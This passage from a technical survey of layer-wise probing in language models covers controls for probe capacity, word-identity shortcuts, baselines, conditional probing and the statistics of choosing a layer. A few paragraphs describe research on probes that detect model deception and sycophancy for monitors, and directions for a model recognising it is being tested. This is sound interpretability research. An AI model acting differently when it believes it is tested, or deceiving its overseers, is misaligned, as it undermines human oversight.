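5. Repeat the real and control tasks over a wide range of penalties, and see whether the onset and peak layers move.

The recurring feature in the second check can also be a position in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position, which preserves the success rate there but removes any other link between activations and labels. The real probes beat this second control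 in all 50 cases at the layers in the main text, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Each control probe used the penalty chosen for the real one, because tuning it separately would have meant comparing probes of different strengths.

The third check can be especially important when the task is easy. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small models to track the nesting depth of brackets, and probes on the transformer reached their ceiling at the first layer. But nesting depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so a linear probe can read it from any representation that contains these counts. Even an untrained attention layer averages over earlier tokens, so it might come close to containing them. Jiang added a follow-up in which the probe had to report which brackets were open, at positions where the counts don't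 help.

Difference-of-means probes need a different version of the controls when researchers build the direction from one set of texts and test it on another. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examines such directions, which are meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The usual score is the largest value of $|\mathrm{AUROC} - 0.5|$ over the layers. This score ignores the sign and picks the best layer, so even a useless direction scores above zero. Noël computed the same maximum for random labels and for random directions. Directions that carried no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of each published score, largely because the two groups of test texts differ in their surface form.

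Restricting the probe can change which layers look good. Abdelwahab and colleagues reduced the activations to the directions of greatest variance before training, so that a probe on 20 directions had only 20 weights. For ambition in Llama-3-8B, the accuracies were:

| Layer | 20 weights | 40 weights | 80 weights | 4,096 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| 15 | 74% | 78% | 80% | 91% |
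| 32 | 73% | 84% | 88% | 92% |

The full probe scores almost the same at layer 15 as at layer 32, and 10 points higher at layer 15 than at layer 1. A probe with 80 weights scores lower at layer 15 than at either of the other two layers. With an onset threshold of 85%, only the full probe would detect the concept by layer 15.

The extra 11 points at layer 15 don't necessarily come from the probe learning the task by itself, since they also appear on new texts. The reduction keeps the directions in which the activations vary most, and part of the concept at layer 15 may lie in directions with little variance. The low-rank restriction that Hewitt and Liang used avoids this problem because the probe's directions are learned during training, but it has no effect on a two-class probe, whose single weight vector already has rank 1. The penalty sweep and the learning curve are better ways to vary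 the capacity of such a probe.

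## Checking whether the probe reads word identity instead of the concept

A probe can pass every test of capacity and still detect particular words instead of the concept. Suppose that most past-tense texts in a dataset contain "yesterday" or "ago", while few present-tense texts do. Even a small, heavily penalised linear probe can then score well by detecting those words. The problem is worst in the early layers, where the words can still be decoded from the activations almost perfectly, so the concept seems to arise in an earlier layer than it does.

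### What a lookup table can score

The simplest way to use word identity is a lookup table. It stores the most common label of each word type in the training set and guesses when it meets an unknown word. Suppose that 90% of the test tokens belong to known types, and that the usual label is right for 94% of them. For the remaining 10%, the guess is right 40% of the time. The table then scores

$$0.90 \times 0.94 + 0.10 \times 0.40 = 0.886$$

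A probe with 88.6% accuracy on this dataset only matches the table, so it gives no evidence of anything beyond word identity. A researcher who set the onset threshold at 85% would probably place the onset at the embedding. A perfect probe would beat the table by only 11.4 points, so differences between layers that look small can matter. For example, a probe with 92% accuracy makes 30% fewer errors than the table.

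Part-of-speech data come close to this example. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, trained probes on LLaMA-3-8B to predict 17 part-of-speech tags in an English corpus of about 252,000 tokens. Accuracy was 0.88 at the embedding and 0.92 at layer 30. A token's embedding doesn't depend on its neighbours, so context explains at most the 0.04 increase.

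Bondielli and colleagues also ran a control task in which each word type got one random tag. They probed the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each layer-30 activation as a small number of active features. The probe reached 0.88 on the real tags and 0.54 on the random ones, and they conclude from this gap that word identity plays a minor role. Their embedding baseline suggests otherwise, since it also reached 0.88 without any context.

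The two checks disagree because a probe can use word identity either by memorising each word's tag or by learning one rule for words with similar vectors. Random tags have no relation to the words' vectors, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Real tags are easier because nouns tend to have similar vectors, so one rule works for most of them. A control task measures only the memorising, so a probe can have high selectivity even if it never uses context.

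### How word identity changes with depth

A researcher can probe for the words themselves to find the layers where a concept probe is most likely to read word identity instead. Li and Subramani did this in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. At each layer, they predicted a word's lexeme, or base form, and its inflection, such as plural or past tense. Their control task gave each word form a random label.

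| Target | Linear accuracy in English | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Lexeme | 0.8–1.0 in early layers, then falling | Close to 0 |
| Inflection | About 0.9–1.0 at all depths | 0.4–0.6 |

Lexeme accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25 in Turkish but stayed at 0.6–0.8 in later layers in Russian and Chinese. Part of the decline may be due to the difficulty of the task, because there are far more lexemes than inflections and rare words cause most of the errors.

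Li and Subramani attribute the high accuracy in early layers to surface correlations because selectivity is near zero. This low selectivity follows almost directly from the task. "Walked" belongs to the lexeme "walk" in every sentence, so the probe can predict the lexeme by mapping word forms to labels, as in the control task. The lexeme curve is therefore most useful for measuring how easily a linear probe can recognise words at each layer.

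The positive selectivity for inflection makes it unlikely that the probe memorised each word, but it could still have used the spelling. Many English past-tense verbs end in "-ed", and Li and Subramani took the activation at a word's last token, which can be that ending when the tokenizer splits the word. Random labels don't follow word endings, so this control task cannot detect the shortcut. Inflection accuracy is also near its ceiling from the first layers, so there is no later onset to locate.

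Word identity does not always fade steadily. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained probes to recover the exact input token from each layer. They studied versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, along with two embedding models, which developers train to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Their probe maps an activation $h_\ell$ to a new vector and compares its direction with the input embedding $e_v$ of every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

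$$z = W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell, \qquad \mathrm{score}(v) = \frac{z^\top e_v}{\|z\|\,\|e_v\|}$$

Each probe's prediction is the token with the highest score. The probes identified tokens best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network. Accuracy then partly recovered before falling again near the end.

With this pattern, selectivity would peak in the middle layers even for a concept that is equally accessible at every layer, so the peak does not show where the model moves from words to meaning. When Rizwan and colleagues tested the same models on classification and retrieval tasks that depend on meaning, performance also dipped at intermediate depth and recovered later.

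### Words elsewhere in the text

A probe at the final token can use words from the whole text once attention has collected them. Abdelwahab and colleagues provide a clear example with their probes for ambition in Llama-3-8B:

| Activation | Accuracy for ambition |
|---|---|
| Final token, embedding | About 50% |
| Final token, layer 1 | 81% |
| Final token, layer 15 | 91% |
| Average over all tokens, embedding | 87% |

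Probe accuracy at the final token jumps from 50% at the embeddings to 81% after the first block, which makes ambition seem to appear suddenly there. The average of the text's embeddings, which contains no word order or context, predicts the label better than the final token does at layer 1. The jump may therefore only mean that attention has started to collect informative words. For a concept that belongs to a whole text, the embedding baseline has to cover the whole text too, because the 50% at the final token is almost no evidence of how informative the words are.

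Abdelwahab and colleagues tried to prevent such clues. They used sentences from old books as templates and had GPT-4o write two texts from each, one with ambition and one without. In one pair, the first speaker aims to reach a million followers, while the second needs the followers to see something. The sentences have similar structures, but their vocabulary still differs, since only the first contains "aim", "reach" and "million".

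They argue that the model still represents more than a collection of words, because averaging fails on longer texts. They tested this on 50 stories of 32 sentences, in which ambition occurs only in the two sentences that link the paragraphs. At layer 13, the output of a final-token probe rose above 0.5 in those sentences and fell below it afterwards. A probe on the running average of all activations did not show this pattern. However, averaging over a long story dilutes any brief signal, whether it comes from words or from meaning. A fairer comparison would average the embeddings over the current sentence only. If that average tracked ambition as well as the final-token probe did, the stories would not show that the probe detects more than words.

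### Holding out words

For a concept that applies to single words, a researcher can split the vocabulary instead of the texts, so that each word type appears in only the training set or only the test set. In the example above, the lookup table would then contain none of the test words, and its accuracy would fall from 88.6% to 40%.

Testing the probe on words held out of training rules out memorised labels, but the probe may still rely on general rules about word vectors. For example, a probe trained on "wonderful" may classify "marvellous" correctly because the two words have similar embeddings. The researcher should therefore run the same test on the embedding layer. Any accuracy above chance there comes from similarity between words, and only a further rise in later layers can come from context.

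Some categories also have too few words to divide. English has only a handful of common determiners, so holding out "the" would remove a large share of the examples. Bondielli and colleagues note that a few detectors for particular word forms can cover all the cases in such a category, without any general representation of it.

Holding out every word is impractical with whole texts, but researchers can hold out topics. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed for five properties that affect blame, such as whether a person acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent harm. Their controlled stories covered eight types of scenario. They trained each probe on seven types and tested it on the eighth, so it could not rely on vocabulary specific to one kind of event. A probe could still rely on words such as "ordered" or "knew", which can appear with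 the same label across many types of scenario.

Another option is to keep the words but measure the probe's accuracy separately on the tokens that the lookup table gets wrong. In the example, the usual label is wrong for 6% of the known tokens, which is 5.4% of the test set. A probe on the embedding should do little better than the table on these tokens. If accuracy on them starts to rise at layer 8, this is good evidence that context begins to override the usual label there.

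The weakness of this test is that annotation errors end up among the few test tokens it keeps, 540 out of 10,000. If annotators mislabelled 1% of the 9,000 known tokens, up to 90 of those 540 could be errors, and a probe that had learned the concept perfectly would be marked wrong on them.

### Pairs that share their words

For some concepts, two texts can contain exactly the same words but have opposite labels. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" are such a pair if the concept is whether the dog is the pursuer. In a model that adds no position information to its embeddings, the two sentences have the same average embedding, so a probe on that average must give them the same label and score exactly 50% on the pair.

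But word position now predicts the label, since the dog is the pursuer whenever "dog" comes before "cat". After adding "The cat was chased by the dog" and "The dog was chased by the cat", it no longer does. These two sentences have opposite labels, so the presence of "was" and "by" doesn't predict the label either.

A weaker precaution is to use the same word at the probed position in both classes. In "Yesterday they cut the rope" and "Every day they cut the rope", the verb is spelled the same, so a probe on its embedding cannot tell the tenses apart. In later layers, attention can carry information about "yesterday" to the position of "cut", and the probe can detect that word even if the model does not represent tense there. The researcher could vary the time expressions and hold some out for testing, but similar expressions will have similar vectors, so the probe could still rely on them.

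Many concepts cannot be tested with pairs of sentences that contain the same words in a different order. It is hard, for example, to rearrange the words of a sentence that expresses ambition so that it no longer does. Limiting the dataset to the rare sentences where this works would change what the probe measures.

### Baselines that use only the text

When a researcher cannot balance the words, they can measure how well the words predict the label. One baseline is the average embedding. Another, called TF-IDF, does not use the model at all. It represents a text $x$ by a weight for every word $w$:

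$$\mathrm{tfidf}(w, x) = (\text{count of } w \text{ in } x) \times \log\frac{N}{n_w}$$

Here $N$ is the number of texts and $n_w$ is the number that contain $w$, so a word that occurs in every text gets a weight of zero. The researcher trains a linear classifier on these weights, using the same texts and the same train-test split as for the probe.

Yu and colleagues found that their probes did better than such a classifier across most layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They don't claim this for the two smaller models, Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, so word choice may explain more of the accuracy there.

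The comparison also favours the probes. Yu and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step and took the activations just before the final judgement, but the TF-IDF classifier received only the scenario. If a model had already written that someone "had a duty" to act, the probe could detect those words and the classifier could not. The classifier should receive all the text before the probed position, including the model's reasoning.

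The baseline should use only the information the researcher wants to rule out, which here is the choice of words without their order. A more powerful text classifier is not always a better baseline, because another language model could work out the concept from the text by itself, and then a probe on any layer could not score much higher.

TF-IDF also gives a single score for the whole model, so subtracting it from the accuracy at every layer lowers the curve evenly and leaves the peak at the same layer. This would be a problem if the surface differences between the classes were easier to detect at some layers than at others.

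*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a preprint about a different use of probes, shows how large this variation can be. It uses them to detect contamination, meaning that a model has trained on a benchmark's questions, by separating those questions from comparable ones outside its training data. In Pythia models, the accuracy of baseline comparisons varied by up to 29.1 points between layers when the two sets of texts came from different periods. In simulations without contamination, comparing the probe's curve with a flat baseline gave a false alarm 72% of the time if surface differences became easier to detect with depth.

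Braun replaced the flat line with a curve from a placebo comparison, which has similar surface differences but no contamination. This removed the bias in simulations but added noise on real models. When Braun re-estimated the baseline with different random divisions of the texts, its standard deviation was 1.30–1.56 times that of the random-label results used for the significance test. The p-value of the only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once the test included this variation. A researcher who subtracts a baseline curve therefore needs to include its uncertainty in the result.

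### When words really do carry the concept

Subtracting a word baseline can also remove too much. "Wonderful" is good evidence of positive sentiment, and "walked" is usually a past-tense form. A model that represented these concepts perfectly would have to respond to such words.

In the ambition example, layer 15 beats the average embedding by only 4 points (91% against 87%), but it could still represent the concept well. The difference measures only what the layer adds to the words, and the words alone already give the right answer for most texts. The difference could therefore be 4 points even if the model had combined all the evidence in the text into one abstract representation of ambition.

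It can also miss information that the layer does add. Suppose that the task is to tell nouns from verbs among 1,000 tokens. For 900 of them, the word settles the answer. The other 100 are words like "drink", which are nouns half of the time and need context. A word baseline scores 95%, because it gets the 900 right and guesses half of the rest. Now compare three layers:

| What a linear probe can read at the layer | Layer alone | Layer minus baseline | Layer and baseline together | Gain over baseline |
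|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the word | 95% | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Only the context of ambiguous words | 55% | −40 | 100% | 5 |
| Both | 100% | 5 | 100% | 5 |

At the second layer, the probe gets the 100 ambiguous tokens right but guesses on the other 900. Subtraction gives this layer the worst result of the three, even though the layer supplies exactly the information the words lack.

Conditional probing avoids this mistake. Hewitt and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the probe the baseline $B$ together with the activation $R$, and compare it with a probe that receives zeros in place of the activation:

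$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Score}([B;\,R]) - \mathrm{Score}([B;\,0])$$

Using context-free word vectors as the baseline, they found that part of speech and similar properties were accessible at deeper layers than ordinary probing had suggested. This would be expected if word identity becomes harder to read with depth while information from context remains accessible.

The gain that Pimentel and colleagues propose also compares a representation with fixed word vectors. With probes of unlimited capacity, the two methods would give the same result, because the contextual vector determines the word, so including the word again adds no information. The methods differ for linear probes, which may be unable to recover the word from a late layer.

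Conditional probing also has limits. The combined vector has more dimensions, so the researcher has to choose the penalty again. A linear probe adds the evidence from the word to the evidence from the context, so it fails when one reverses the meaning of the other. For example, if the baseline encodes "happy" or "sad" and the activation encodes whether "not" is present, the sentiment is an XOR of the two. The gain from adding the activation can then be zero, even though the two together determine the label.

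A gain of zero also does not show that the layer lacks the concept. If every past-tense verb in a dataset had a distinctive form, the word baseline would already be perfect and no layer could improve on it. So it is best to report accuracy for the layer, the baseline and the two combined.

### Tracing predictions to words

Researchers can also examine which words a trained probe relies on. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, did this for probes that identify the relation between two entities, such as "crosses" for a bridge and a river. They tested 16 relations on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and trained the probe on the outputs of individual attention heads, with five examples per relation. Each output is a sum over earlier tokens and the probe is linear, so they could split every prediction into contributions from those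 tokens.

Popovič and Färber used TF-IDF to find the words most typical of each relation in the training examples. The probe's evidence followed these words only weakly (average rank correlation 0.095–0.115). Only 5.3–7.7% of the wrong predictions followed them closely. The researchers conclude that word cues may contribute to the probes' predictions but are not their main basis.

The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest, because the second test covers only errors and a word cue usually leads to the right answer. For example, "bridge" does not express the relation "crosses", but it often occurs with it and would help the probe classify such texts correctly. About half of the positive evidence fell on words typical of the predicted relation. Relations whose examples used similar words also tended to have higher probe precision.

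A contribution from the position of "bridge" need not come from the word itself, because in later layers the activation there also contains information from earlier words. The study makes it unlikely that the probes only match typical words, but it doesn't show how much of their accuracy depends on those words.

### Position and prompt features

Other surface features besides word identity can correlate with a label, including a token's position. Bondielli and colleagues found features in their sparse autoencoder that seemed to detect particular parts of speech but responded to the first token of a sentence. In test sentences beginning with "I", such a feature can look like a pronoun detector. When the researchers put a different kind of word at the start, the features responded to that word instead.

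The two position controls in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, where probes predict whether a patch will succeed, show how much a probe can gain from position. The average AUROC over 25 tasks was:

| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B, layer 29 | Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

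The middle row shows that a linear probe can partly identify positions, even for questions not in its training set. The last row shows that the success rate at a position predicts the outcome of a single patch only slightly better than chance, so position explains little of the average score. The one exception among the individual tasks was causal judgement in Qwen, where the real probe reached only 0.524, slightly below the probe for random position labels.

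Positive and negative texts can also differ in length, punctuation or format. If 70% of the positive texts end in a full stop and 70% of the negative ones end in a question mark, a rule based on the last character alone scores 70%. A researcher can collect such features without the language model and train a small classifier on them. If the classifier beats chance, the researcher can balance the feature, hold it out or add it to the baseline in conditional probing, as with words. Testing the probe on a format absent from training is especially useful, as the new template in Diera and Scherp's study showed.

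### The same problem in distances and directions

Geometric measures need the same controls, even though they involve no trained classifier. Suppose that "wonderful" occurs once in 30% of positive reviews, once in 5% of negative ones, and that every review has 20 tokens. If $e$ is the embedding of "wonderful", the difference between the class averages at the embedding already contains the term

$$\frac{0.30 - 0.05}{20}\,e = 0.0125\,e$$

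Words that occur more often with one label make the token embeddings differ between labels, so the separation score is above zero before the first block runs. The residual stream carries this difference forward unless a block cancels it.

Word identity can make a concept's direction look more stable across layers than it is. Suppose the words contribute $(3, 0)$ to the difference of means at every layer, and the model adds $(0, 3)$ from context at layer 10. The cosine between the directions at layers 0 and 20 is then 0.71. A researcher might conclude that the early layers already contain much of the concept's final representation, when the two directions share only the contribution of the words.

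Rizwan and colleagues tested distances directly. They used groups of three texts: an original $a$, a paraphrase $p$ with the same meaning, and a distractor $d$ that shares many words with the original but means something else. A layer succeeds on a group if

$$\mathrm{dist}(a, p) < \min\{\mathrm{dist}(a, d),\ \mathrm{dist}(p, d)\}$$

The success rate would be one in three if each of the three distances were equally likely to be the smallest. Later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably than earlier ones. But failures remained common even in the later layers on the harder of the two datasets, where the distractors change an object, an attribute or a relation. The embedding models were almost perfect on the easier dataset, which mainly swaps names, but they struggled when only a colour, a size or the roles of two participants changed.

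The failures were most frequent around the middle of the network, in the same region where the token probes did worst. A layer at which words are hard to identify can therefore still place texts with the same words close together. One reason is causal attention, which gives "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in Illinois" the same activations at their first six words. If each word is one token, the averages over the seven positions can differ only through the last one:

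$$\|\bar h - \bar h'\| = \frac{\|h_7 - h'_7\|}{7}$$

A paraphrase such as "Chicago is a Canadian city" differs from the original sentence at almost every position, so its average can lie further away even though it means the same thing. Using only the last token does not solve the problem, because the original and the distractor often end in the same word when the changed name comes early in the sentence. On the easier dataset, the last token did worse than the average.

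A researcher who measures meaning by the distance between activations needs comparison texts with a known amount of word overlap. If a paraphrase and a distractor each share half of their words with the original, a smaller distance to the paraphrase is much better evidence that the layer represents meaning than it would be if the overlap were unknown.

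## Choosing a layer when curves are flat or methods disagree

After these checks, a researcher has one or more curves over depth and still has to choose a layer. Often several neighbouring layers score almost the same, or a probe and a geometric measure peak at different depths. Reporting only one layer then leaves out most of what the researcher knows about the location, so the result should include its uncertainty.

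### Testing a lead between two layers

In the earlier example with eight layers, accuracy peaked at 94% at layer 5 and was 93% at the layers on either side. With $n = 400$ test texts, the standard error of an accuracy $a$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{400}} \approx 0.012$$

or 1.2 percentage points. The lead of one point amounts to four texts, so it settles very little.

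Comparing two separate standard errors wastes information, however, because both probes face the same texts. A strangely worded text will probably fool both of them, and only the texts on which they disagree can show that one layer is better. If $b$ texts are right only at the first layer and $c$ only at the second, then

$$\text{difference} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

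Suppose the probes at two layers have accuracies of 94% and 92% on the same 400 texts. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points, and a lead of 2 points looks like noise. But if the probes disagree on only ten texts, and the first layer's probe is right on nine of them, the paired standard error is 0.8 points. McNemar's test, which computes how often ten fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as nine to one, gives $p = 0.02$. A lead of one point on 400 texts can't reach significance by this test, because even if the probes disagree on only four texts and the same probe is right on all four, $p$ is 0.125.

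The paired test is fair for two layers that the researcher named in advance, but it overstates the advantage of a peak layer picked because it scored highest. A bootstrap handles all the layers together. The researcher draws 400 texts from the test set with replacement, recomputes the whole curve, notes the peak, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. Each draw uses the same texts at all layers and keeps contrast pairs together. The result is a distribution of peak layers. For example, the peak might be at layer 5 in 48% of draws and within layers 4–6 in 93%. This distribution reflects only the choice of test texts. To include the effect of the training texts, the researcher has to redraw those too and retrain the probes.

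### The bias from picking the best layer

As with shuffled labels, the highest test accuracy among 32 layers is too high on average, because the top-scoring layer tends to be one whose score was raised by chance on the test texts. If every layer had a true accuracy of 94% and their errors were independent, the best of 32 would score about 96.5% on 400 texts. The bias is usually smaller, since neighbouring layers share most of their errors. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured this bias on 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using probes for properties such as the last letter of a word. Picking the peak layer on the test data raised accuracy by 0.1–1.9 percentage points, depending on the task. This increase is negligible for a claim that the model represents the letter at all, but it is as large as many differences between layers.

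The remedy is nested cross-validation, which keeps the choice of layer away from the texts that measure performance:

1. Set aside a fifth of the texts as the outer test set.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the rest for every combination of layer and penalty, and choose the best combination.
3. Retrain the probe with that combination on all the texts outside the outer test set.
4. Score it once on the outer test set.
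5. Repeat with other random divisions, recording both the score and the chosen layer.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, followed this procedure with 50 outer divisions. The probe read Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 36 layers, at the last token of a programming task. It had to predict whether the code that the model was about to write would pass its tests. There were 444 tasks, and the model's first attempt passed on 40% of them. The layers competed as follows:

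| Layer | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times chosen out of 50 | 13 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Layer 30 was chosen most often, but in fewer than a third of the data splits. In a separate sweep of eight layers, cross-validated AUROC ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878, with layer 30 the highest. The outer AUROC of 0.881 measures the whole procedure of choosing a layer and then training a probe, not the performance of layer 30 in particular.

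These results don't support even a range as loose as "somewhere around layers 29–33". Di Cicco recorded only layers 29–36, on the grounds that linear separability increases with depth in image classifiers. The second most frequently chosen layer is at the edge of that range, so the true peak may be earlier. The 50 divisions also reuse the same 444 tasks, so their results are not independent. For the same reason, Di Cicco's interval of ±0.008 around the AUROC mostly reflects the random division. For a new sample of 444 tasks, the usual approximation gives a standard error of nearly 0.02.

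The evidence that the signal exists is much stronger than the evidence for where it is located. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, but the probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from every activation dimension.

### Reporting a range of layers

A simple way to express a flat top is to list every layer whose score lies within a set distance of the best. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, did this for probes on Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 blocks. The probes read the last token of a factual question, before the model started to answer. The distance was one standard deviation of accuracy across five cross-validation folds:

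| What the probe predicts | Questions | Best layer | Range | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the question concerns something after the training cutoff | 784 | 13 | 10–20 | 0.982 ± 0.005 |
| Whether the model will refuse or answer wrongly | 549 | 28 | 16–28 | 0.894 ± 0.019 |
| Whether the answer will be correct | 784 | 18 | 10–28 | 0.824 ± 0.031 |
| The same, for facts from before the cutoff | 296 | 18 | 9–28 | 0.848 ± 0.038 |
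| The same, for obscure facts from before the cutoff | 153 | 7 | 1–28 | 0.805 ± 0.063 |

For the obscure facts, the range covers every layer except the embedding, so Kazei concludes that "layer 7" means nothing there. There is also no location to report when the activations add nothing beyond the text, and here a classifier that used only simple features of the question text scored 0.830, more than the best probe.

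Kazei's ranges are wider than a standard-error rule would make them because they use the standard deviation across folds, which describes how much accuracy varies between test sets a fifth of the size of the data. The standard error of the average is roughly that standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{5}$, which is 0.028 instead of 0.063 in the last row. The better distance is the standard error of each layer's difference in accuracy from the best layer, paired by fold or text. It can be much smaller still when the layers make the same mistakes. A reader can't interpret a range of layers without knowing which distance the researcher used.

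Onset layers are often better determined than peaks. Near the threshold, the error in the onset is roughly

$$\text{error in layers} \approx \frac{\text{standard error of accuracy}}{\text{rise in accuracy per layer}}$$

If accuracy has a standard error of 1.2 points and rises by 8 points per layer, the estimated layer has a standard error of 0.15 layers (1.2 / 8). If accuracy rises by only 1 point per layer, the standard error is 1.2 layers. The slope is zero at a peak, so small errors in accuracy can move the estimated peak a long way.

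A single layer is therefore a fair summary only when resampling selects it nearly every time. Otherwise a range is more informative, or a range for each peak if the curve has two. A researcher who still needs one layer, for example to build a monitor, can choose it by a rule fixed in advance. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, took the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC. For deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AUROC was at least 0.996 at all layers from 11 to 20 and exactly 1.000 at layers 12 and 13, so the rule selected layer 12.

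The same rule gave layer 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and layer 20 for whether a situation is high-stakes. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that more complex behaviours are easiest to detect at later layers. But the deception probe was also almost perfect at layers 19 and 20. The ordering depends on a difference of at most 0.004 in AUROC, and a rule that picked the latest near-best layer would have put deception at about the same depth as the other two.

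### When the wording of the prompts decides

Resampling texts measures uncertainty about texts of the same kind, but not about the researcher's choice of prompt wording, which can matter more. Noël tested this on evaluation awareness, a model's tendency to recognise that it is being tested. The usual direction is the difference in mean activations between prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe ordinary use, and it is scored at the layer where it best separates other texts.

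Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task texts. Three of the pairs shared one description of a test, in which human supervisors monitor the session. Their scores in four sizes of Qwen2.5 were:

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
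| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used the first pair would report that awareness grows with size, while one who used the third would report that it shrinks. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 gave a negative one.

Correlations over four models can easily be extreme by chance, so Noël recomputed each pair's trend on separate halves of the scoring texts. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.78, so the wording accounts for much of the difference. The pattern also appeared in Qwen3 and OLMo-2, where the correlations were again a mix of positive and negative, though most were positive. The size of the effect in practice depends on how much researchers' wordings differ, and Noël's 36 pairs were designed rather than sampled from published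 prompts.

The directions also changed from one pair of descriptions to another. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees, while two estimates from the same pair, each using half of the texts, had a cosine of 0.9995. More texts with the same wording would therefore give a very precise estimate of a direction that holds only for that wording. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably by their scores takes about nine or ten pairs, while most studies use one.

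The experiment with 36 pairs tracked the score, which is a maximum over layers, but not the layer at which that maximum occurred. Both come from the same curves, so a claim about the layer also requires repeating the analysis with several wordings and reporting the peak layer for each.

### Choosing a layer without labels

Training a probe at every layer requires labelled texts. Some researchers have tried to find good layers from the shape of the activations alone. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared several such measures:

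- Prompt entropy measures how evenly the activations of one prompt's tokens spread over different directions.
- Curvature measures how sharply the activations turn from one token to the next. If $v_t$ is the step from token $t$ to token $t+1$, it is the average angle between $v_t$ and $v_{t+1}$.
- InfoNCE and DiME compare altered copies of the same text. They reward layers at which two copies of one text resemble each other more than they resemble other texts.

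Intermediate layers often outperform the final layer on practical tasks, and curvature, InfoNCE and DiME correlated strongly with task performance. Prompt entropy dipped in the middle layers of autoregressive models. Skean and colleagues interpret this dip as information compression.

Averages of these measures can be misleading. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) found that prompts can split into two distinct groups by prompt entropy in the middle layers of transformers, most clearly on a dataset of medical conversations. The average then describes neither group. The paper does not establish what causes the split.

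Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, compared geometric selection with probes on the same data, on a much larger scale. They trained linear and nonlinear probes at every layer of 25 models on 13 datasets. Most of the models were encoders, which read a text in both directions like BERT, and all had between 66 and 581 million parameters. This gave 617 curves, one for each combination of model, dataset, way of pooling the tokens and type of probe. They then counted the third of the network in which each curve peaked:

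| Curves | Number | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task: classifying a text | 287 | 42% | 10% | 48% |
| Task: classifying a pair of texts | 158 | 13% | 30% | 56% |
| Task: rating the similarity of two texts | 82 | 13% | 40% | 46% |
| Task: multiple-choice questions | 90 | 33% | 34% | 32% |
| Pooling: average of all tokens | 144 | 61% | 10% | 29% |
| Pooling: last token | 150 | 33% | 28% | 39% |
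| Pooling: summary token at the start | 244 | 11% | 22% | 67% |
| Pooling: both sentences of a pair | 79 | 23% | 38% | 39% |

For classification, averaging the peak layers would give a layer near the middle of the network, where only a tenth of the curves peaked. The pooling method affected the peak's location at least as much as the task did. Averaging over all tokens tended to produce peaks in early layers, as expected if the words alone often reveal the label. The summary token became useful only after attention had collected information in it.

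Comparing exact peaks also made the curves look more different than they were. In left-to-right models on multiple-choice questions, the best layer was in the first third in only 46% of cases, but in every case some layer in the first third scored within 0.01 of the best.

Batra and colleagues then built a selector that uses no labels, the Stable Geometry Index. For every layer $\ell$ it adds four terms:

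$$G_\ell = R_\ell + C_\ell + S_\ell + P_\ell$$

The term $C_\ell$ rewards a high effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that the activations use. If $\pi_i$ is the share of the $i$-th singular value in the sum of all of them, the effective rank is

$$e = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \pi_i \log \pi_i\Big)$$

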